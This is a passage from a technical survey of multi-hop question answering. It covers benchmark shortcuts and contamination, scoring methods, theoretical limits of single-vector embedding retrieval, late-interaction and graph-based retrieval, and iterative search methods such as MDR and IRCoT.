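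Distractors strong enough to fix this problem are hard to find. Min and colleagues used their own model to pick the eight paragraphs most likely to fool it. Its score fell to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after training on similar distractors. In the full-wiki setting, it scored only 38.4 with ten retrieved paragraphs and 39.1 with 500. Adding the gold paragraphs to the 500 raised the score to 53.1, so much of the difficulty in that setting comes from finding the right paragraphs, and even with 500 competing paragraphs a model does not have to combine two.

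Given these results, a system's score on HotpotQA cannot show whether it uses the links between the ten paragraphs it reads, though it may use them. Descriptions of the dataset have been slow to reflect this. In May 2026, *A²TGPO* (2026) still listed HotpotQA among datasets whose answers no single passage can supply.

2WikiMultiHopQA has the same weakness. Ho and colleagues ran a model that reads one paragraph at a time on all their questions. It answered about 80% of them, and they moved those into the training set. A model of this kind still scored 55.9 on the finished dataset.

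### MuSiQue

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built questions from the bottom up, so that they could test every link before anyone wrote the full question:

1. They collected single-passage questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. They dropped any that none of five trained models could answer, since these were probably errors.
2. They paired two questions if the answer to one was a name that the other mentioned. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and so leads to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
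3. They removed the linking name, which leaves "Who succeeded ___?", and had trained models answer from the right passage and nine distractors. If the models succeeded, the pair went out. Only 26.5% of these later questions survived. Pairs also went out if models could answer the opening question without any passage.
4. They joined the surviving pairs into structures of two to four hops, and 17 crowd workers turned each structure into a single question, here "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

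The resulting dataset has 24,814 questions, each with 20 paragraphs, its sub-questions and their answers, and one supporting paragraph per hop. The hops are arranged in six ways. Some arrangements are simple chains, and in others a third hop depends on two independent ones.

Longer chains make shortcuts more useful to a model, which is why the filter matters. If a model answers each hop correctly with probability p, it gets through k hops with probability p^k. For p = 0.8, that is 0.64 for two hops and 0.41 for four. A model that skips to the last hop succeeds with some probability r, regardless of the chain's length. If r = 0.5, following the steps is more accurate for two hops, but the shortcut is more accurate for four. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want r to be below p^k. If the questions have no shortcut, accuracy should fall as chains grow, and it did for their model that works hop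 by hop. Their model that reads everything at once scored about 42 at every length, which suggests it was not following the chain.

They then trained deliberately handicapped models on equal amounts of data from each of the three benchmarks. The table gives answer F1, with the human annotators' score for comparison.

| What the model receives | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
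| The question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| All the paragraphs, but no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| The question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| People, with everything | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

The one-paragraph model scored 59.2 on MuSiQue without the masking filter and 32.0 with it. It scored 85.1 when Trivedi and colleagues split the questions at random, which let the same sub-questions appear in both training and testing. MuSiQue takes its distractors from the gold paragraphs of other questions, because a model could otherwise learn to tell gold paragraphs from ordinary Wikipedia text without reading the question.

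MuSiQue reduces the shortcuts but does not remove them. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filter with models trained on the final data, about a fifth of the later questions in the validation set failed it. The method also produces questions that few people would ask, such as when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region that contains Philipsburg.

Researchers still use all three benchmarks. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) uses them to train and test systems that search, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trains on MuSiQue's sub-questions.

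### Answers remembered from training

The questions in all three benchmarks are about facts in Wikipedia, which is part of language models' training data. MuSiQue used models from 2021 to check that the opening question could not be answered without the documents, but current models can recall far more facts. They may therefore answer without using the documents.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, measured how quickly newer models learn the answers to a test's questions. They gave three of Alibaba's Qwen models questions about films from a test made in March 2024, without any documents. A model whose training data ended in June 2023 answered 24.4% correctly, one with data up to October 2023 answered 34.3%, and one with data up to mid-2024 answered 43.9%, although it had fewer than half as many parameters as the other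 two. On a general ranking of ability the newest model was only 6.7% ahead of the oldest, so most of the gain probably came from facts it had seen in training.

One remedy is to invent the facts, as the library example does. For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 15 fictional timelines of ten events each, 1,800 news articles about the events, and questions about them. They compared the names with Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones. To stop the model from retelling real news under new names, they had it propose several incompatible next events and picked one at random. In one multi-hop question, the system must find out which journalist started a scandal about a company's suppliers, and then what she doubted about the certification scheme that followed.

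Because Glockner and colleagues know which article contains which fact, they can withhold an article and check whether the model responds that it cannot answer. They also add questions with a false assumption or a detail that no article covers. One limit of the test is that it supplies the articles, so it does not measure search. Another is that GPT-4o wrote everything in it. Glockner and colleagues also discarded the 42.5% of questions that GPT-4o could not answer from the relevant sentences. This removed faulty questions but may also have removed the hardest good ones.

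The other remedy is to use text newer than the models' training data. Lin and colleagues' HybridRAG-Bench collects recent scientific papers on a chosen topic, extracts a network of entities and relations from them, and has a language model write questions that follow paths through the network. Anyone can repeat the process with newer papers once models have been trained on the current ones. About a third of the benchmark's 2,869 questions are multi-hop. In a sample of 300, annotators judged 92% of the reference answers correct.

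Even when a test uses fresh text, some questions can be answered without the documents. One Qwen model, prompted to reason step by step but given no papers, correctly answered only 18% to 26% of the multi-hop questions, depending on the topic and difficulty. But it correctly answered 83% to 92% of the questions about what would change if a method or condition were different. The reference answers to these questions are cautious reasoning, which a sensible general reply can match.

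### How scoring changes the result

Suppose the reference answer to the library question is "Torvik" and a system writes "She was born in Torvik." Exact match gives it nothing. F1 combines precision, the share of the system's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that the system produced:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is 1/5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.33. Checking whether the output contains "Torvik" gives full marks, but it would also accept "either Torvik or Melby". Exact match therefore favours systems that have learned the expected format, and string matching favours long answers that name several candidates.

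Developers adapt their systems to the way they are measured. On MuSiQue, the system described in *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) rejects its own answers if they are longer than 15 words or merely repeat a bridge entity, so part of its score reflects these rules.

Scores fall further under stricter measures. Yang and colleagues' baseline answered 44.4% of HotpotQA's development questions exactly right, but only 11.6% when it also had to name exactly the right supporting sentences. Trivedi and colleagues made a second version of MuSiQue that pairs each question with a copy whose accompanying text lacks a needed fact. A system earns credit only if it recognises which of the two is answerable. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model's score on the test set fell from 35.7 to 2.3.

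A language model can judge whether an answer means the same as the reference. This allows for differences in wording, but it makes results depend on the judge. *BrowseMaster* (2025) uses a small specialised judge for three web-search tests and GPT-4o for two others. Glockner and colleagues avoided a judge in NeoQA because of the cost, and because an ambiguous question can have several valid answers. NeoQA instead offers seven options, one of which is that the question cannot be answered, so a random guess is right one time in seven. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, test the same models on MuSiQue with exact match and on NeoQA with multiple choice, so the two percentages are not comparable.

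### Tests for systems that search the web

Newer tests give the system a search tool and access to the open web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but short and easy to check. People wrote the questions and confirmed that the systems available at the time could not answer them. DeepSearchQA has 900 tasks that ask for a complete list of answers, so the system must find every relevant document on the web.

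*LoHoSearch* (2026) argues that writing such questions by hand is expensive, and that only human checking supports the claim that each has a single answer. Several groups therefore generate questions from networks of linked entities. *DeepResearch-9K* (2026) takes 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, expands their entities into a larger network and picks longer paths through it. *OffSeeker* (2026) builds its network from rarely documented relations and deletes overly specific clues. *DRBENCHER* (2026) picks the answer first, then writes a question that requires identifying an unnamed entity, looking up its properties and doing arithmetic with them.

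Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Search*, argue that most of these questions still give away too much. A HotpotQA-style question might ask "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?", which spells out every step. A BrowseComp-style question would ask for a former footballer who presents on a certain radio station and whose wife, a Labor candidate in 2007, is at least 20 years younger than him, so the task becomes finding the person who fits every attribute. Their own benchmark, WebDetective, asks "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?", and the system has to work out for itself that it can reach the answer through his brother and the brother's stepmother.

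On the real web, a single page would answer the questions in WebDetective, so the benchmark uses an altered copy of Wikipedia. Song and colleagues start from a question that one link answers, remove that link and find the shortest remaining path to the answer. They then mask the names along the path, so a system can discover each entity only by visiting the page before it. They keep a question only if a strong language model fails without the evidence, succeeds with all of it and fails when any one piece is missing. People then checked the remaining questions, which left 200.

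The altered Wikipedia makes a simple question artificially hard, and some chains are weaker evidence for their answer than a direct statement would be. For example, the chain through Kane Cornes's brother makes the answer likely but doesn't prove it, because brothers can have different fathers.

WebDetective also scores search separately from the use of evidence. It records which pages the system visited and asks the model directly about any fact on the path that the system did not look up. If the visited pages and the model's own knowledge together cover the path, a wrong answer counts as a failure to use the evidence. Otherwise, the search was insufficient, and the system earns credit for declining to answer.

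## Why one search often misses the second document

A system that searches only once ranks every passage by how well it matches the question. For a chain such as the library question, it will usually find the first passage but often miss the second, because the second is about a person the question does not name.

### The missing bridge entity

Suppose the question is "In which town was the architect of the Larne Street Library born?" Passage A, "Ada Quill designed the Larne Street Library", contains the library's full name. Passage B, "Ada Quill was born in Torvik", shares only the idea of a birthplace with the question. The name Ada Quill distinguishes passage B from other passages about birthplaces, but that name is not in the question.

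In a keyword search, passage A matches "Larne", "Street" and "Library", while passage B matches only "born" and a few other common words, which add little to its BM25 score. If 100,000 passages state where someone was born, and nothing in the question favours one over another, passage B would rank about 50,000th among them on average. Passage C, "The architect of another library was born in Melby", ranks far higher because it matches "architect", "library" and "born".

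A dense retriever does not need shared words, but it has the same difficulty because it computes the question's vector from the question alone. That vector can be close to passages about the library, and fairly close to passages about architects and birthplaces in general. But nothing makes it closer to Ada Quill's biography than to another architect's, unless the encoder learned in training who designed the building.

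Qi, Lin and colleagues gave an early description of this problem in *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (2019). Their example question asks which novel by the author of *Armada* will be adapted into a film by Steven Spielberg. The question does not name the author, Ernest Cline, and searching with it does not easily find the article about him.

Qi and colleagues measured the effect in HotpotQA's full-wiki setting with an ordinary keyword search engine. For each gold paragraph, they built an "oracle" query, a phrase chosen because it overlaps with that paragraph. The phrase for the second paragraph could come from the question or the first paragraph. One question asks which government position the actress who played Corliss Archer in a film held, and its second oracle query is "Shirley Temple". They compared the top five results from each oracle query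 with the top ten results for the original question. The oracle queries raised recall, the share of gold paragraphs found, by 6.68% for the first paragraph and 49.09% for the second.

Qi and colleagues built the oracle queries knowing the target, so these queries are a best case. But both conditions used the same index and search engine. This means a plain keyword search could often find the second paragraph, and the original question was a poor query for it.

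Mavi and colleagues report that BM25's accuracy falls from 53.7% on HotpotQA's easy questions to 25.9% on its hard ones. Most of the easy questions can be answered from a single paragraph. The hard ones need two paragraphs, and the model that the dataset's makers used to sort the questions also failed to answer them, so the missing name is probably not the only cause of the fall.

Dense retrieval shows the same pattern. *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026) examines 50 HotpotQA questions for which a dense retriever left a gold passage out of its top five. In most of them, the first gold passage ranked high and the passage about the bridge entity ranked between 6th and 90th. A passage about the diplomat Ron Dermer ranked 49th, and one about the New York Jets' 1964 season ranked 90th.

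Top-k accuracy can hide such misses, so researchers often use a stricter measure for multi-hop questions. *Combining Lexical and Dense Retrieval for Computationally Efficient Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021) counts a search as successful only if both gold passages are in the list.

### How many sets of passages a vector can return

Single-vector search also has a mathematical limit that applies even when no names are missing. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, by Weller, Boratko and colleagues, describes it. The search returns the k passages that score highest against the question vector. If the vectors have few dimensions and the collection is large, some sets of k passages are not the top k for any question vector.

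To state the theorem, suppose there are n passages and that all question and passage vectors have d numbers and a length of 1. For every possible set of k passages, there must be a question vector that scores each passage in the set at least 2γ higher than each passage outside it. The number γ is the margin. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k passages out of n. Then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

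and therefore

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof shows that the question vectors must keep a certain distance from one another, and then counts how many can fit:

1. Take two different sets of k passages, S and T. Some passage i is in S but not in T, and some passage j is in T but not in S.
2. The question vector for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the question vector for T scores j at least 2γ above i. So the difference between the two question vectors has an inner product of at least 4γ with the difference between the two passage vectors.
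3. Passage vectors have length 1, so the difference between two of them has a length of at most 2. The two question vectors must therefore be at least 2γ apart.
4. Draw a ball of radius γ around every question vector. The balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ.
5. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius. The large ball therefore has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones, which is the same as (1 + 1/γ)^d.

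With a million passages and k = 2, there are 499,999,500,000 possible pairs. A margin γ of 0.1 makes 1 + 1/γ equal to 11, so vectors with d dimensions allow at most 11^d sets. Eleven dimensions allow at most about 285 billion, which is too few to cover every pair, and twelve allow at most about 3.1 trillion. The vectors therefore need at least 12 dimensions.

The number of dimensions required grows quickly with k. For a million passages and the same margin, it is 52 for sets of 10, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. DPR's 768 dimensions are too few to return every set of 1,000 passages with this margin. For pairs, the bound is only 14 dimensions even with DPR's 21 million passages, so DPR has far more than the bound requires for a question with two gold passages.

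The theorem gives a minimum, and the number of dimensions needed in practice may be much higher. To estimate it, Weller and colleagues left out the language model and adjusted the vectors directly until every pair of documents ranked as the top two for some question vector. With 12 dimensions, this worked for up to 47 documents. For 100 documents it took 19 dimensions, although the theorem requires only 4. They fitted a curve to the results for 4 to 45 dimensions and extended it, which suggested that 768 dimensions would be enough for 1.7 million documents and 4,096 for 250 million.

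### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also turned the all-pairs problem into a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents is a short profile listing things an invented person likes. Its 1,000 questions have the form "Who likes quokkas?", and each has exactly two correct answers. The correct answers all come from the same 46 people, and the questions cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs.

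The best single-vector model had a recall of 18.9% in its top 100 results, and five other leading models scored between 3.3% and 12.9%. BM25 reached 93.6%. On a smaller version of the dataset with only the 46 relevant profiles, the models' recall in the top 2 was between 19% and 54%, and none found all the correct profiles even in the top 20.

Keyword search does well here because the questions repeat the words of the profiles. When Weller and colleagues replaced the listed items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, to below the scores of most single-vector models. The score of Qwen3's embedding model fell by 38.9%.

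The theorem alone cannot explain these failures. The direct optimisation fitted 47 documents into 12 dimensions, so the 46 profiles also fit, and the models have between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions. Weller and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the models have other weaknesses. They do find that longer vectors help, with the recall of Promptriever, the best model, rising from 5.4% with 512 dimensions to 18.9% with 4,096.

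LIMIT's answer sets also overlap more than those of multi-hop question sets. For each question, Weller and colleagues add up how much its answer set overlaps with those of the other questions. The average total is 28.5 for LIMIT and 0.11 for HotpotQA. Across all of HotpotQA's questions, a retriever has to return only a tiny part of all possible document pairs.

### Replies to the theorem

Several papers from 2026 argue that the difficulty lies in training the models, and not in the number of dimensions.

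The first reply is that 2k dimensions are enough to return every set of up to k documents, whatever the size of the collection, if any margin between scores counts, however small. *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves this. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar construction, which needs five dimensions for LIMIT.

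The five-dimensional construction is short enough to follow. Number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give document j the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). The question's five numbers are the coefficients of a polynomial, and the score of document j is the polynomial's value at j. To return documents 3 and 7, choose the polynomial

score(j) = −(j − 2.5)(j − 3.5)(j − 6.5)(j − 7.5)

Documents 3 and 7 both score about 3.9. All the other documents have negative scores, including document 5 at −14.1 and document 1 at −134. The same method works for any pair in a collection of any size.

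No practical system could use these vectors, because the millionth document's vector would contain the number 10^24, and after rescaling to length 1, the vectors of neighbouring documents would be almost identical. Wang and colleagues name limited numerical precision as an obstacle. The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper had no margin. In the revised version, they accept that without a margin the requirement depends only on k, and they base their argument on the theorem with a margin.

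Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a number of dimensions proportional to k × ln(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient to come close to the largest possible margin for all sets of k documents in a collection of n. That margin is about 1/(2√k), or roughly 0.35 for pairs. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in the size of the collection adds the same number of dimensions. They offer this as the reason about a thousand dimensions can serve very large collections.

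Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the experiment that adjusts vectors directly. With the sigmoid loss, the vectors needed far fewer dimensions than with the loss function that Weller and colleagues used. This makes the extended curve and its figure of 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions doubtful, because the curve's shape depends partly on the training method. The curve also extrapolates from results for at most 45 dimensions to several thousand.

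Other replies examine why trained models fail on LIMIT if enough dimensions are available. Weller and colleagues had trained a model on similar questions about other things that people like, and its recall in the top 10 reached only 2.8%. They concluded that unfamiliar data was not the problem. S and colleagues instead trained on some of LIMIT's own questions and tested on the rest, and recall in the top 10 rose from about 1% to about 40%.

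Some of that gain probably comes from memorising. The answers to all of LIMIT's questions are among the same 46 profiles, so a model can learn from the training questions which profiles are ever correct. Ranking those 46 first in random order would give a recall of 22% in the top 10. After training, the correct profiles were always in the top 50, as expected if the model had learned to do this.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the document vectors of existing models fixed and calculated, for each question, the question vector that best separates the correct documents from the rest. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these ideal vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents. Real question encoders mostly retrieved less than half, even after training on questions from the same dataset.

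The trained encoders had learned their training questions almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that need some reasoning to match to a document, a Qwen3 model with 2,560 dimensions had a recall of 98% on the training questions and 25% on new ones. On LIMIT, the same model answered all the training questions, but its recall on new ones was 6.8%. Picking two of the 46 relevant profiles at random would give a recall of 4.3%.

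This experiment shows that a suitable question vector exists, but an encoder may still be unable to produce it. Wikum and colleagues find each ideal vector by looking at the correct documents, whereas an encoder has only the text of the question. They also construct a search task in which a small network could find the right documents, but any training method that relies on averages over the data would take exponentially long to learn it. They acknowledge that the task is contrived.

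Some of the LIMIT failures come from how models represent long lists. Each LIMIT profile lists 48 things. If a profile's vector is the sum of 48 unrelated unit vectors, rescaled to length 1, its inner product with any one of them is only 1/√48, or about 0.14. Vectors in real models are also not unrelated. S and colleagues measured an angle of 62 degrees between "feta cheese" and "wrestling" in a Qwen3 model, whereas unrelated vectors would be about 90 degrees apart. With 50,000 profiles, some wrong ones will score higher than the right ones by chance, and more will do so as the collection grows. When S and colleagues added a million web passages to a small collection of scientific papers, a single-vector model's recall in the top 10 dropped by about 20%.

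The replies weaken the claim that today's vectors are too short for questions with two gold passages, but they do not show that length is irrelevant. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) systematically varies the number of dimensions and derives formulas that predict search quality from it. Length could also become a limit for questions that need hundreds of passages at once, such as counting something across a library's annual reports.

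LIMIT does not test chains of facts, because every question names the thing that both correct profiles contain and so has all the information the search needs. For the library question, some vector close to both passage A and passage B almost certainly exists, and the method that Wikum and colleagues use would find it. The question encoder cannot find it, even with longer vectors, because it would need the fact that the architect is Ada Quill.

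### More passages and reranking

The simplest fix that still uses a single search is to retrieve more passages. In the HotpotQA cases above, the passage about the bridge entity was within the top 90, so a list of 100 would have included all of them. This works when the second passage has something in common with the question apart from the missing name. For example, a question about a film may be fairly close to the director's biography even if it doesn't name the director. The biography in passage B has no such connection to the library, and a list of 100 will not include a passage ranked 50,000th.

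Because a longer list also brings in more distractors, many systems retrieve about 100 candidates, rerank them with a cross-encoder, and pass on only the best few. Reranking can only reorder passages that the first search found. The usual cross-encoder also scores each passage separately. When it scores passage B, its input is the question and "Ada Quill was born in Torvik", but not passage A, so it cannot tell that this birthplace matters and may reasonably score passage C higher. Training on multi-hop questions can teach it that biographies are often useful for questions about birthplaces, but not whose biography to choose.

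Reading several passages together solves this part of the problem. A reranker that reads pairs could connect A with B, but 100 candidates form 4,950 pairs, and it would have to score each one. A language model can read the whole list at once. Weller and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles of the small LIMIT version and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, and it answered every question correctly, while the best embedding model's recall in the top two was below 60%. The comparison is uneven, because no model can read 50,000 profiles for every question, let alone 21 million passages. But it suggests that a model that reads the candidates together can rank them well once the search has found them.

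### Several vectors for each passage

Late interaction stores one vector for every token, so it doesn't have to fit a list of 48 things into a single vector. It compares the question token "quokkas" with each of the profile's tokens and keeps the best match, so the other 47 things on the list do not dilute that match. In Weller and colleagues' test, a late-interaction model, GTE-ModernColBERT, had a recall of 54.8% in the top 100 on LIMIT, compared with 18.9% for the best single-vector model.

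Training widens the gap between late-interaction and single-vector models. In Wikum and colleagues' experiment, the same late-interaction model reached 99.8% on new LIMIT questions, while the single-vector Qwen3 model reached 6.8%. S and colleagues found that training on LIMIT also reduced a single-vector model's recall in the top 100 on MS MARCO, the set of real Bing queries, from 63% to 38%. The late-interaction model's recall fell from 83% to 82%.

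Theory also supports an advantage for several vectors. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) points out that earlier work had left open whether one vector with as many numbers as all the token vectors combined could do the same job. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs questions and documents for which single vectors need exponentially many numbers to rank every relevant document above the irrelevant ones, while token vectors need only a moderate number. On ANDOR, a benchmark the paper builds from these hard cases, single-vector models scored poorly and improved only slightly with training, while multi-vector models started higher and improved a lot.

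*NeoMME* (2026) describes several techniques that reduce the storage and search time of late interaction, for example by merging token vectors or discarding unlikely candidates early. It also warns that mathematical constructions and synthetic benchmarks do not show that late interaction is better on every task.

For the library question, late interaction helps with passage A. The tokens "Larne" and "Street" match the same words in passage A exactly, so a passage about another library is less likely to displace it. Passage B still scores only on "born" and perhaps on "town" matching "Torvik", and thousands of other biographies match in similar ways. No question token matches "Ada Quill". Storing several vectors per passage preserves details in the text, but the detail needed here is missing from the question.

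### Links computed in advance

The remaining way to keep a single search is to connect passages A and B before anyone asks a question. Both mention Ada Quill, so a system can find the connection while building the index and use it later to bring in passage B whenever the search finds passage A.

*Association Is Not Similarity* does this by training a model on pairs of passages that belong together, even if their texts do not resemble each other. The model's scores then help rank the search results. On HotpotQA, this raised the share of gold passages in the top five by 8.6 points, to 91.6%. Almost all the gain came from questions where the dense retriever had missed a gold passage. Recall rose by 28.5 points on those questions and fell negligibly on the ones the retriever had already handled. The Ron Dermer passage moved from 49th to 2nd place, and the passage about the Jets from 90th to 4th.

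These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on new questions. The 20,742 training pairs come from both parts of the dataset, including the part used for evaluation, so the model had already seen which passages go together. The result shows that links stored in advance can help a single search find the second document when the links are known. Finding those links without a list of questions and gold passages is harder.

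Graph methods find links by processing the collection. In HippoRAG 2, one of the best known, a language model extracts the facts in every passage before any search, as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. From passage A it would extract "Ada Quill – designed – Larne Street Library", and from passage B "Ada Quill – was born in – Torvik". The system builds a graph in which each name is a node and each fact links two names. Every passage is also a node, linked to the names that occur in it. Extra links connect names with similar embeddings, such as "A. Quill" and "Ada Quill".

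When a question arrives, the search has three steps:

1. The system compares the question's embedding with the embeddings of the extracted facts, and a language model discards the facts that are not relevant. For the library question, "Ada Quill – designed – Larne Street Library" should remain, because it contains the library's name.
2. The names in the remaining facts, here Ada Quill and the Larne Street Library, become starting points, or seeds.
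3. Relevance spreads from the seeds along the links, and the system returns the passages with the highest scores.

The third step uses personalised PageRank, a variant of the method Google first used to rank web pages. It models a random walk through the graph. Each move either jumps to a randomly chosen seed or follows a random link from the current node, with equal probability in this example. A node's score is the share of time the walk spends there.

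The graph for passages A and B has five nodes: two names in passage A, the town in passage B, and the two passages. Ada Quill links to all four of the others. The library links to Ada Quill and passage A, and Torvik links to Ada Quill and passage B. Solving the equations for the long-run shares gives these scores:

| Node | Score |
|---|---|
| Ada Quill | 0.40 |
| Larne Street Library | 0.33 |
| Passage A | 0.13 |
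| Passage B | 0.07 |
| Torvik | 0.07 |
| Passage C | 0 |

Passage B's text hardly resembles the question, but it gets a positive score because one link connects it to Ada Quill. Passage C closely resembles the question but scores zero in this example because it has no link to either seed. HippoRAG 2 would score it above zero, because it also gives every passage a small starting weight based on its similarity to the question. If 5% of the jumps went to passage C, it would score about 0.03, which is about half of passage B's score.

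In effect, the system makes the first hop while building the index. The fact that matches the question already contains the bridge entity, so the system doesn't need a second search for her name.

The graph depends on the extracted facts, so if the language model missed the sentence about the architect, the path from the library to Ada Quill may not exist. Two people with the same name can merge into one node, which raises the scores of passages about the wrong person. A name that occurs in thousands of passages, such as London, divides its score among them, so no single passage gains much. Building the graph also takes a lot of computation. For DPR's copy of Wikipedia, a language model would have to read 21 million passages, and then new ones whenever the collection changed.

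A graph helps less when the question already contains the names needed for the search. Answering "Where was Ada Quill born?" requires only passage B, so spreading relevance to its neighbours can only add distractors. An ordinary search can also find both articles for a comparison question such as the one about Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant.

Better links also do not help when the ordinary retriever could already have returned the missing passage. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026), whose baselines include HippoRAG 2 and other graph methods, argues that a system that searches repeatedly may miss such a passage because it never sent a query for it.

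## Searching in several steps

After reading passage A, a system can use the name Ada Quill, which is not in the question, in a second query. The hard part is producing that query automatically and keeping later queries on the right subject.

### Multi-hop Dense Retrieval

Xiong and colleagues extended DPR from single passages to chains of passages with Multi-hop Dense Retrieval (MDR). MDR makes its first search as DPR does. It then joins the question and the passage it found into one text, encodes that text as a new question vector, and searches the same index again. The encoder has to learn in training that the name "Ada Quill" is the part of passage A that matters for the next search, because MDR never writes the name out as a query.

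The probability of a chain of n passages is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(p₁ … pₙ | q) = P(p₁ | q) × P(p₂ | q, p₁) × … × P(pₙ | q, p₁ … pₙ₋₁)

Each step has the same form as the probability in DPR's training:

P(pₜ | q, p₁ … pₜ₋₁) = e^(pₜ · qₜ) / sum of e^(p · qₜ) over all passages p

Here qₜ is the vector that encodes the question together with the passages found so far, and the dot is the inner product. Xiong and colleagues fixed n at 2 because HotpotQA questions need two passages.

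HotpotQA's collection has more than five million paragraphs, which form over 25 trillion ordered pairs, so MDR cannot score them all. It uses beam search instead. It keeps the k best first passages, runs a new search for each, and ranks the resulting chains by the sum of their inner products. Suppose k is 2, and the library question alone scores passage C at 10, passage A at 9 and passage B at 4. MDR keeps C and A and searches again with each. The scores are invented:

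| Chain | Score of first passage | Score of second passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| C, then A | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| A, then C | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| C, then B | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Passage B scores 12 when the query includes passage A, because both passages contain "Ada Quill", and only 5 when the query includes passage C. The chain from A to B has the highest total score. With k = 1, MDR would have kept only passage C and ended with C and A, which leave out the birthplace. Adding the scores is a shortcut, since the logarithm of a chain's probability also subtracts the logarithm of each step's denominator. The second step's denominator depends on the first passage, so ranking chains by total score can give a different order from ranking them by probability.

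Training uses DPR's loss at each step, with the gold passage for that step as the positive. This requires knowing the order of the passages, which HotpotQA does not record. Xiong and colleagues treated the passage that contains the answer as the last one. When they ignored the order, recall in the top two results fell from 65.9% to 17.6%, lower than with a single search. They also used one encoder for both questions and passages instead of DPR's two, which raised recall by six points. The table compares recall on HotpotQA's development questions.

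| Search | Top 2 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 10.3 | 29.1 | 36.8 |
| Keyword search plus pages linked from the results | 17.3 | 50.0 | 62.7 |
| One dense search, as in DPR | 25.2 | 45.4 | 52.1 |
| MDR | 65.9 | 77.5 | 80.2 |

A cross-encoder that reranked MDR's 100 best chains ranked a chain with both gold passages first for 81.2% of questions. With the ELECTRA reader, the system answered 62.3% of HotpotQA's test questions exactly right. The previous best system, which follows Wikipedia's links, scored 60.0% and took about ten times as long per question to reach similar accuracy. Following links is unusually helpful on HotpotQA because the dataset was built from pairs of linked articles.

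MDR found almost all the passages for comparison questions, which name both subjects. Xiong and colleagues examined 50 errors that remained after reranking on questions with a bridge entity. In half of them, the retrieved chain of passages also answered the question. Most of the rest occurred because dense search is weak at matching exact names.

That weakness also affects systems that split a question into sub-questions. Xiong and colleagues took 100 bridge questions that people had already split, filled in the correct answer to the first part, and searched for each part with a single-hop dense retriever. Recall in the top two was 50.0%, compared with 54.9% for MDR, even though the split questions already contained the bridge entity. One question asked for the birthday of the author of *She Walks These Hills*. Its second part became "What is the birthday of Sharyn McCrumb?", and the retriever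 returned a biography of the actress Tané McClure. Keeping the book's title, which the split had removed, might have prevented the mistake.

MDR always makes two searches, but Xiong and colleagues also trained a version that decides after the first passage whether to stop, so one model can handle both simple and multi-hop questions. Compared with separate models, the share of questions with the answer in the top 20 results fell by about one point on Natural Questions and five points on HotpotQA.

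### Writing between searches

Large language models made it possible to write the next query in ordinary words without training a retriever for it. They answer hard questions better when they write out their reasoning first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Self-Ask, from 2022, prompts a model to write a sub-question and answers it through Google's search engine before the model continues. For the library question, the model might write "Who designed the Larne Street Library?" and, after finding the name, "Where was Ada Quill born?"

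Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, used the reasoning itself as the query. Their method, IRCoT, works as follows:

1. The system searches with the question and collects a few paragraphs.
2. The language model reads the question, the paragraphs and its own reasoning so far, and writes the next sentence of reasoning.
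3. The system searches with that sentence and adds the results to the collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model writes "answer is" or has taken eight steps.
5. The model reads up to 15 collected paragraphs and answers from scratch.

One example question asks in which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The article on the ride does not give the country, but it names the manufacturer, Mack Rides, and the model can then search for that name to find where the company is based.

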